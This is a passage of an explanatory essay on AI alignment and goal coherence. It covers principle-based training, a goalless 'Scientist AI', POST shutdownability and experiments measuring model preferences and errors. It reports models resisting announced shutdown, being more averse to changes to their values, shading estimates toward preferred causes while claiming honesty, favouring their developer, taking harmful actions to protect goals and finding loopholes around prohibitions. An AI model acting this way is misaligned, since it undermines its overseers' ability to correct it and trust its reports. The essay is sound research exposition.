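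Such a model could still work towards distant results. If a firm told it to increase profits over ten years, it would plan for profits to follow the instruction, and a copy with different instructions would plan for something else. Carlsmith would like models to have no long-term goals beyond those their instructions imply. He sees commercial demand for AI that plans over years, but little for AI with ambitions for the whole future of the universe. He also doesn't think the coherence theorems rule out a model like this, since they don't require an agent to keep the same preferences over time.

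He thinks this design can tolerate odd motives. Suppose a model has learned to value "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. Bob and Sally may also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to cheat there. Similarly, image classifiers recognise cats in new photographs even though certain doctored images fool them and would not fool a person. A strange concept becomes dangerous only if it leads the model to misjudge a dangerous situation that it actually meets, and if the resulting mistake involves seeking power. Many mistakes would be weird but would not involve seeking power.

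Carlsmith also distinguishes recognising a cat from producing the most catlike image possible. The second task requires a more accurate concept, because it pushes the concept to its extreme. A long-term goal works like the second task, since the agent looks for the future that scores highest. Such a goal also gives the agent a reason to gain power. A principle about actions works more like a filter, because the model discards the options that violate it and chooses among the rest on other grounds.

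The filter is less secure if part of the model searches for ways past it. Suppose schmonesty wrongly approves one dishonest action in a thousand. A model that only checks an action it already had other reasons to take will rarely encounter this error, but one that searches a million dishonest actions for any that pass will find about a thousand.

AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith counts it among the two biggest difficulties for his proposal. If the pump firm teaches its agent never to split a bill, an agent still trying to keep the queue short may ask suppliers to send two smaller invoices. If the firm forbids that, the agent may ask them to divide the order. Carlsmith points out that a model with perfectly human principles would have the same problem if it had enough routes to power, so strange concepts are not the cause. His main remedy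 is to reduce the number of routes by limiting what the model can do. Developers could also state the purpose behind the prohibitions, perhaps by telling the model to remain open to correction, and have other AI systems search the instructions for gaps.

The other big difficulty is how much weight to give a principle. A model will break a principle that has too little weight if the prize is large enough, but giving the principle absolute priority may make the model useless. For example, an agent with an absolute ban on paying for missing goods might pay nobody, because any delivery slip could be forged. Carlsmith favours a large but finite weight, which some prize could still outweigh. His proposal therefore also relies on keeping large prizes out of the model's reach.

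This reliance also explains why Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a model with many drives will probably have at least one that no amount of resources can satisfy, which would give it a reason to take over. Carlsmith replies that the model might still decide against a takeover because it dislikes the means, fears failing or is content with what it has. That seems a good reply if a takeover would be difficult and risky for the model, but it is weaker if the model could succeed easily in many different ways.

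Carlsmith's evidence is that current models behave fairly well in situations outside their training. When they misbehave in tests, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. But a model only pretending to be well behaved could produce much of the same evidence, and Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make behaviour harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than people, and hopes that less capable models can help researchers find an alternative first.

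### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay, and the company's approach has much in common with it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains principles and the reasons for them instead of giving a long list of rules, because the company expects narrow training to have broad effects. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional subject, even when this didn't help them, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person.

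The constitution does keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties. They restrict Claude's own actions and do not give it the goal of preventing such weapons, so it can always obey all of them by refusing. This avoids one of Carlsmith's worries about absolute rules, that every available option might break one of them. Under the constitution, Claude should also give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even where its own ethical reasoning supports doing so, in case training has given it bad values.

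In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, along partly similar lines. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation of the other four. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed advice on style. It argues that instructions can't cover everything a more capable model will face, so the model needs to use judgement within firm boundaries. The company was also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

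Both companies are counting on models to apply a principle to cases nobody trained them on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a reason to think they can. Thorstad criticises a mathematical model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, however that set treats new situations. On this assumption, an AI that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to walk away. Thorstad thinks this is badly wrong about today's leading models, which learn what theft is and reliably decline new invitations to steal.

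OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, ran a more direct test in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about a set of principles against covert action before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test unlike its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the principles may explain only part of the drop.

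A model taught the reasons for its rules can conclude that a reason doesn't apply in a particular case, a risk that teaching bare rules doesn't have. Herd feared that a model reflecting on its goals would reinterpret them in this way. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions and the priority it gives to oversight are meant to hold even when the model finds an argument against them convincing. But they cover only the dangers Anthropic thought of, and elsewhere the company relies on the model's judgement.

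### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing an AI's goals altogether. They think an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate how probable an answer is.

The system would have two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits and how short its description is. Each extra bit of description halves the weight. An inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by averaging over the theories. Because nobody could compute the full average, a neural network approximates it.

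The pump firm's old records show why the averaging matters. The goods always arrived before the invoice, so the records fit two rules equally well: pay for whatever the firm ordered, or pay for whatever it ordered and received. If the longer rule takes two more bits to state, it gets a quarter of the shorter rule's weight, or 20% of the total. The systematic agent acted only on the shorter rule, whereas a Scientist AI would keep both and report a 20% chance that the firm should not yet pay for the valves at sea. That would be enough for a cautious firm to hold the invoice.

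The Scientist AI would also treat what people write as evidence about the world. If its data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would infer that someone had written it and estimate separately whether it was true. Bengio and colleagues think this would make its answers more trustworthy than those of a language model that has learned to continue text as a person might.

They expect that goals would not emerge, because training would have only one best solution, the correct probability for every question. An AI that gives those probabilities cannot also choose its answers for their effect on the reader. A forecast can still influence events, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote. To prevent this, they would ask the AI about an imagined world in which it does not exist or cannot affect anything. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities,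 so they also plan safeguards against goals that might arise from its errors.

Most of this was still a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published it in February 2025. Researchers had tried the inference methods only on specialised problems, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a leading AI model to generate. The group planned to start by fine-tuning an existing model to estimate the harm that might follow from a user's request, and to train the full system from scratch later. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the work.

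The proposal's weak point is that someone could build the predictor into an agent. A user could ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, have a program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The combination would pursue the goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and would have the Scientist AI check each question and answer and withhold any answer whose estimated probability of harm was above a set limit. They want the checker to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and say laws and international treaties would also be needed.

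A checker can stop a user who has to go through the developer, but someone who has a copy of the model can remove the checker. A predictor without goals would therefore protect people better against goals that arise by accident in training than against goals that other people supply.

### No preference about shutdown

Thornley has argued that capable agents can have incomplete preferences, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving agents such preferences so that they accept shutdown. He intends this as a backup in case developers fail both to make an agent do what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Both of those aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, it is acceptable for an agent to stay in use by satisfying its user, but not by manipulating them. Thornley thinks a simpler pattern of choice would be easier to instil.

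Suppose the invoice agent cares only about clearing invoices, and is exactly indifferent between clearing 20 before the firm shuts it down at noon and clearing 40 before a shutdown in the evening. If it could clear 41 by the evening, it would prefer the later shutdown and might resist the earlier one. If it could clear only 39, it might try to bring the shutdown forward. Thornley would train the agent to have no preference between trajectories, or possible lives, of different lengths. It would then choose at random between the noon and evening shutdowns, whether it could clear 39, 41 or 4,000 invoices by the evening. Between two trajectories of the same length, it would still choose the one with more invoices cleared. He calls this pattern "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST.

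Outside such simple cases, an agent usually chooses between actions that make an early or late shutdown more or less likely. Thornley considers two actions, X and Y, that leave the same shutdown times possible. He proves that, given POST and some further conditions, the agent prefers X to Y if Σ u(X | l) is greater than Σ u(Y | l), where u(X | l) is the value it expects from X if shutdown comes at time l. The agent adds up these values for all the possible shutdown times and ignores how likely each time is. Suppose the agent could spend part of the morning disabling its off switch, and would handle five fewer invoices as a result.

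| Action | If shutdown comes at noon | If shutdown comes in the evening | Expected invoices | Sum for Thornley's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 20 invoices (90% likely) | 40 invoices (10% likely) | 22 | 60 |
| Disable the switch | 15 invoices (10% likely) | 35 invoices (90% likely) | 33 | 50 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of invoices disables the switch, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because disabling it means five fewer invoices whenever the shutdown comes. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, including one the firm never intended. But it assumes that the agent gives something up by resisting shutdown, and the agent could still do harm before anyone decides to shut it down.

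To train this pattern, developers put an agent in the same situation repeatedly, without letting it remember its earlier choices, and lower its reward for choosing the same length of life again. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. With two possible lengths, an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time if it collects everything it can. The second time, it gets about 0.95 for choosing the same length and about 1.05 for switching. Since it can't remember what it chose, it does best by choosing each length half the time.

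In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) had already found that simple agents collecting coins on a grid could learn this. Cullen and colleagues trained more advanced agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. On one grid, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and takes the best coin within reach either way.

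On the new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for choosing lengths at random, where an even choice between two lengths scores 1. They collected 74% and 75% of the coins available for the length they chose, which was 11% and 18% better than agents with ordinary rewards. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. A language model choosing from five written options scored 0.96 for randomness and always took the best coin.

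Another account of this work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a test in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened, a kind of situation they hadn't been trained on. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. Influencing shutdown had been the most likely choice on more than half the prompts, and after training it almost never was. The training carried over to the new situation, but a 30% chance of interfering would still be far too high for an agent that could do serious harm.

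Even if the training worked perfectly, the agent might later acquire the missing preferences. It wouldn't need them to avoid money pumps, because it could also do that by making a plan and sticking to it, as Thornley proposes. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example is harder to answer, because their two friends gain by agreeing to more complete preferences. But the example doesn't apply directly to Thornley's agent, because the friends keep the pizza they have when they disagree, while the agent chooses at random when it has no preference.

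Further training seems a more serious threat. If the firm later rewarded the agent only for clearing invoices, it would teach the agent to prefer the evening shutdown. Thornley notes that in the usual training set-up, where an agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one best strategy involves no random choice, and an agent that learns such a strategy has complete preferences. Developers would probably have to keep using the special reward whenever later training let the agent affect its own shutdown, and then retest the agent.

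Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. An agent on the grid would press the button only half the time even if the extra move led to a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent that maximized it would prefer to run longer and might resist shutdown. Their defenders could answer that people should decide how long an agent runs, and a firm that wants more invoices cleared can leave its agent on. This answer is weaker when only the agent knows how much it could achieve in another hour.

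Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard a problem as the proposal assumes. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he asks. Similarly, an agent that cared about people's wishes might prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop, and could take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided an announced shutdown 88% to 95% of the time to finish a list of maths problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in the OpenAI models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

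Those results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But the dog drops its find because it cares what its owner wants, and Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that didn't learn that kind of concern in training. An experiment with models that stop when clearly asked can't show what such an agent would do.

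## Do models become more coherent as they become more capable?

People who fear systematic models expect goal coherence to grow with capability. If it does, conflicting motives offer only temporary protection, and a model with a misaligned goal grows more dangerous simply by becoming more capable. If it doesn't, a very capable model might still pursue different goals on different days, and developers would have less reason to fear a long-term plan and more reason to fear accidents. The question also matters to people who hope to predict a model's behavior from a few tests.

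Researchers have measured whether a model's preferences are consistent with each other and whether it repeats the same mistakes. Consistent preferences are much closer to goal coherence, but mistakes are easier to score because science questions, unlike preferences, have right answers.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

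They then looked for a single scale that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a coffee mug has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The gap is then one standard deviation, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If a model's choices had no underlying order, no set of numbers would predict them well.

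Such a scale predicted the choices of more capable models better. Larger models also had firmer preferences and contradicted themselves less. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, the pattern that a money pump exploits. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected-utility maximizers do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. This result is the most direct evidence about goal coherence because it connects the models' rankings to their answers to open questions, though many answers did not match the rankings.

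Some of the preferences would worry people who fear systematic models. Larger models were more averse to future changes to their values, especially changes that would reverse a strong preference. But they also tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion, and their preference for non-coercive power did not grow with model size.

### Seven versions of one outcome

A scale that fits a fixed list of choices may not predict new choices well, so Ajayi and colleagues changed the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder". A ladder about a polluted river, for example, might run from slightly cleaner to clean enough to drink from. GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a sensible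 order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed the checks.

The researchers compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven steps beat one fixed statement. A curve passed only if it never fell from one step to the next step up, so even a dip from 50% to 48% failed it. The table gives the share of curves that passed for models tested both with and without time to reason before answering.

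| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (the smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (full size) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Every GPT-5.4 model scored higher with reasoning, and Nano with reasoning beat the full-size model without it. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Mini beat the full-size model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may give the small model more coherent values than the larger one has.

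The failures arose when models compared a ladder's steps with something else, not because they misread the ladder. When shown two steps of the same ladder, a model picked the higher one 97% of the time on average.

These results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Across all 16 set-ups, 59.5% of curves passed, but a curve has six upward steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right 92% of the time would pass only about 61% of curves. Random triples from a list of 500 outcomes also tend to contain very different things, such as a parrot and a war, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A model can rank its broad priorities consistently and still be inconsistent about small differences.

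The pass rate can also overstate coherence, because a flat curve passes. If a model prefers every version of the river to some fixed statement, its curve never dips, even if the model didn't notice the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the flattest curves, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any set-up. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the share of curves that passed but lowered the share with a reliable trend, from 86% to 77% in Nano. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from models settling firmly on one side of a comparison, which is a coarser kind of consistency than the ladders were designed to detect.

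Coherence also depended on the subject. Among models with reasoning on, an average of 89% of curves passed when the ladders concerned life and species, but only 39% passed when they concerned personal freedom. The rate for religion was almost as low. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a larger model trained on the same disagreements to resolve them.

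### The same choice in a news article and a school essay

People usually ask a model to write something rather than to state its preferences, and its values affect what it writes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, both with no task and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

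Models ranked the 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts. The correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Mazeika and colleagues had reported such rates as facts about a model, for instance that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

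In school essays, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

Random variation does not explain these shifts. In a companion experiment, the researchers asked models to compare countries on things like beauty and life expectancy. Changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of the comparisons they tested, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the randomness of the model's answers did so in 5%.

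Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, was the least sensitive to context, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. We would expect the opposite if capable models settled on one set of values, but five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend. Greater sensitivity may also reflect skill, because a good writer adapts to the genre. Trhlik and colleagues could not distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

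The shifts were also partly predictable from the context. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more in video scripts and countries of the Global North more when they had no task. The models were therefore somewhat systematic in how they varied, which would help an inspector who tested every context in which a firm planned to use a model. But this regularity gives little support to the idea that one goal lies behind all the choices.

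### From a preference to an action

A preference matters for safety only if it affects what a model does when nobody asks about it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In half the trials, the researchers reversed the rule. They measured bias as 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that sent money to the good cause. The bias is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model whose estimates always send money to the good cause.

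Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so roughly nine in ten of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6's bias was 0.16. In one trial where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then lowered its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. Along the way, it repeatedly wrote that it was giving its honest estimate.

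Some preferences turned up in several unrelated tasks, which is a small-scale form of goal coherence. Claude models, for example, favoured Anthropic, their developer. They gave lower odds of the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic. They described research on careers as more favourable to changing jobs when the job offer came from Anthropic. When asked to pick the best of several answers, a Claude coding agent chose those labelled as the work of an older Anthropic model more often than those labelled GPT-4o, although one model had written them all.

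OpenAI's models showed no such loyalty in the forecasts or the career advice, and when they marked answers, they showed it on only one of the two sets. Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Models of broadly similar ability differed so much that capability alone can't explain the bias. Betley and colleagues note that many of the effects were small and do not claim that the models pursue these values everywhere.

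Stated preferences can still predict behaviour quite well. The researchers had GPT-5.5 rate 100 leisure activities, then asked it in a separate conversation to pick randomly between two of them. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Giving the model a clock whose digits it could use as random numbers reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. A coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, reduced it to 0.14.

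Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied more serious choices, in which Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. They scored each goal's importance and each harm's severity by having the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other. They then tried to predict how strongly the model leaned towards harm in 252 combinations of goals and harms, using the formula a + b × importance − c × severity.

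The formula explained 56% of the variation in combinations the researchers had held back, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. The model weighed goals against harms by something like a general rule, even though no earlier question had paired a goal with a harm. It also usually acted in line with its answer. It made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time when the harmful option was in place as its answer, compared with about 3% when its answer was to refuse.

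The model did far less harm when the setting was more realistic. In a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 45% of runs when told that only this action would save its goal. The rate fell to 25% when it had to work this out from open messages, and to 3% when it also had to find the messages. In that last condition, 84% of runs ended with the model neither doing the harm nor refusing to do it, so the low rate alone doesn't show that the model had scruples.

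The model's patchy skills, rather than its preferences, protected people here. Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, so their results cannot show how coherence changes with capability. But they suggest that a model with the same preferences would do more harm if it were better at reading its mail.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that scatter

The other kind of evidence comes from errors. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail by missing in the same direction every time or by missing in all directions, so they split each model's error into two parts:

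error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means almost all its error comes from variation between attempts.

For example, three models might each answer the same four-option question 30 times, where A is the correct option. Each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. A model's bias² is the squared distance between its average answer and the correct answer, and its variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average.

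| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| A 15 times, and B, C and D 5 times each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A 27 times, and B, C and D once each | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The model in the bottom row is easily the best of the three, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes have no pattern. The measure doesn't depend on how many mistakes a model makes. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, but found much the same results with the version in the table.

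The researchers tested models current in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench), where they recorded which checks each attempted repair passed. They also asked questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 attempts per question.

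The clearest finding was that, on every task, errors were more scattered on questions that made a model reason longer or take more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also separated length from difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

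This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ladder experiment, where reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' preferences more orderly, because the two studies varied different things. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence rose when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on that question, perhaps because long attempts are often ones in which the model has lost track of the problem.

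Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind on the general knowledge questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became less scattered on easy questions, but stayed equally scattered or became slightly more so on the hardest ones. The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

### Learning to walk downhill

To study goal-seeking in a controlled setting, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a function. They used the function f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape. It was about fifty times as steep in one direction as in another, so the lowest point was harder to reach. Each model received its current position as a string of digits and predicted the next step. The researchers then ran the model on its own output, feeding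 each step back in as the new position.

Larger models did better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They learned where the minimum was sooner than they learned to move toward it steadily. Hägele and colleagues see this as a small version of the safety question, since the larger models acquired roughly the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. This is somewhat encouraging, but the training data contained only one objective and demonstrated it perfectly, so the models had no opportunity to learn a wrong one.

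The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in the science test and found that averaging E of them divides the variance by about E without changing the bias. For the model in the middle row of the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.67 to 0.17 and leave bias² at 0.33, so error-incoherence would drop from two thirds to one third. Averaging works for answers but seldom for actions, because most actions, such as the pump firm paying an invoice, can't be repeated and averaged.

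### The dispute over what the errors mean

When the work appeared, Hägele and colleagues called their measure simply "incoherence" and concluded that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would almost never make a mistake, and the critique questions why that score should reassure anyone about the model's goals.

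Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, accepted the point about the broken model but not the conclusion about the accurate one. He replied that if a very accurate model's rare failures are scattered, its mistakes will differ between copies and over time, which he considered a better position to be in. He made an exception for a model whose training had directly taught it a bad goal. That is a large exception. For example, an invoice agent rewarded for a short queue gets closer to its training objective as it improves, and splitting a bill to avoid a manager's signature isn't an error by that standard.

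Hägele and colleagues allow for this case. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what its training rewards and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was almost absent from their tasks, because the rewarded answer to a science question is the right one. In tasks with badly chosen rewards, they expect the second gap to become the main source of error as models improve.

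Another objection is that difficulty explains the trend. Harder tasks cause more slips, and there is no obvious reason why a hidden goal would cause errors more often on harder tasks, so the share of error that comes from slips should rise in any case. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. But a long chain of reasoning might still make more of the wrong options look defensible, whoever is doing the reasoning. In that case the scatter would come from the question and would reveal little about the model. The link between length and scattered errors seems solid, but its cause is unresolved, and Hägele and colleagues did not investigate it.

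The most important objection for goal coherence is that a wrong answer isn't a goal. A small model can make the same physics mistake 30 times without having the wrong answer as its goal, and a good poker player bluffs at random while her aim stays the same. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a model secretly pursuing its own ends would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true of a model that has started to act on those ends. A model that was waiting to act would answer the test questions as well as it could, so its errors would look like those of any other capable model.

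The two sides also interpret the results on model size differently. The critique cites Google's Gemma 3 models, whose errors became less scattered with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings the study features show the opposite trend. These are the valley experiment and his 2023 survey of people's impressions, though the survey adds little to the case about language models. The underlying disagreement is about method. He expects measured trends to forecast the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in models' overall error have often held from small systems to large ones.

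In response, Hägele and colleagues renamed the measure "error-incoherence", and one of them conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied, especially for superintelligence. In the revised summary, they describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also acknowledge that the method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, so it provides little evidence about hidden or open-ended goals. They still present the results as a piece of evidence that failures on long tasks will tend to look like accidents. That claim seems reasonable for models whose training rewarded the right thing.

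### How longer tasks and scattered errors fit together

Success on ever longer tasks doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because a model can improve at long tasks while its remaining errors become more scattered. Suppose an agent closes a firm's monthly accounts 40 times from the same records. The old version fails 20 times, 12 of them because it mishandles refunds in the same way. The new version fails only 4 times, which raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, but each failure has a different cause.

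Training may tend to produce this pattern. If a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, the mistake lowers its reward every time for the same reason, which gives training a clear signal to correct it. A slip that happens once in 40 attempts, at a different place each time, is much harder to train away. The valley experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Slips also accumulate. If a walker strays one pace to the left or right at random with every step, she will typically be about 10 paces off course after 100 steps and about 100 paces off after 10,000. To finish a long task, an agent therefore has to notice and correct its slips, for example by running its code again or rereading its instructions. Success on long tasks is good evidence that models have learned to do this, which is a form of coherence within a task. But it doesn't show whether a model pursues the same goal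 across tasks. If a model did pursue a misaligned goal across tasks, the same habit of correcting slips would help it achieve that goal.

### A measurement that could settle it

A decisive test would have to measure goals across tasks, in models that differ mainly in capability. Researchers could take several sizes and generations of one model family, trained as similarly as possible, and give each model a few hundred varied jobs. In every job, the model would have a small opportunity to serve some other end by doing the job less well. That end might be favouring the model's developer, avoiding replacement or gaining access to more computers. Each job would have two versions, like the giraffe bet, that differed only in whether doing the job less well served that end. A difference in behaviour between the versions would reveal a preference.

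The researchers would then fit one set of goals to the model's choices in half the jobs and use it to predict the choices in the other half, including some kinds of job absent from the first half. For comparison, they would fit a separate set of goals to each kind of job. If the single set predicted choices in the new kinds of job well, and did so better for more capable models, people who fear systematic models would have the evidence they now lack. If these predictions were no better for more capable models, the defenders of patchy models would be right that coherence does not come with capability.

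Researchers running such a test would also have to openly instruct each model to pursue each end, to find out whether it could. Otherwise they might mistake inability for a lack of goals, as an evaluator might have done with the model that never found the right messages. And they would have to repeat the jobs over weeks with models that keep their memories, because the kind of goal Seth Herd fears, one that a model settles on through long reflection, would not appear in a fresh conversation.

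Even then, the researchers could test only for goals they had listed. A model that had those goals but recognized the jobs as tests might decline every opportunity to pursue them, and its record would look the same as that of a model without them. Ruling this out would require reading a model's goals from its internal workings, which interpretability researchers cannot yet do for large language models.

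## Does a bad aim learned in one setting spread evenly to others?

Developers train a model in some settings, and people then use it in many others. Those who fear systematic models expect a bad aim learned in one setting to appear in all the others. If the aim stayed close to where the model learned it, a bad lesson in coding would mostly affect code. Uneven spread also makes testing harder, because an inspector may miss a fault that appears only in settings she doesn't test.

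In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that matched the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues it in a situation where the two differ. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general, even in areas unrelated to that task. The invoice agent that paid for valves still at sea came close to goal misgeneralization, since its rule had matched the firm's wishes in all the old records. It would have shown emergent misalignment if learning to pay bad invoices had also made it insult suppliers and lie to the auditor.

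### Running past the coin

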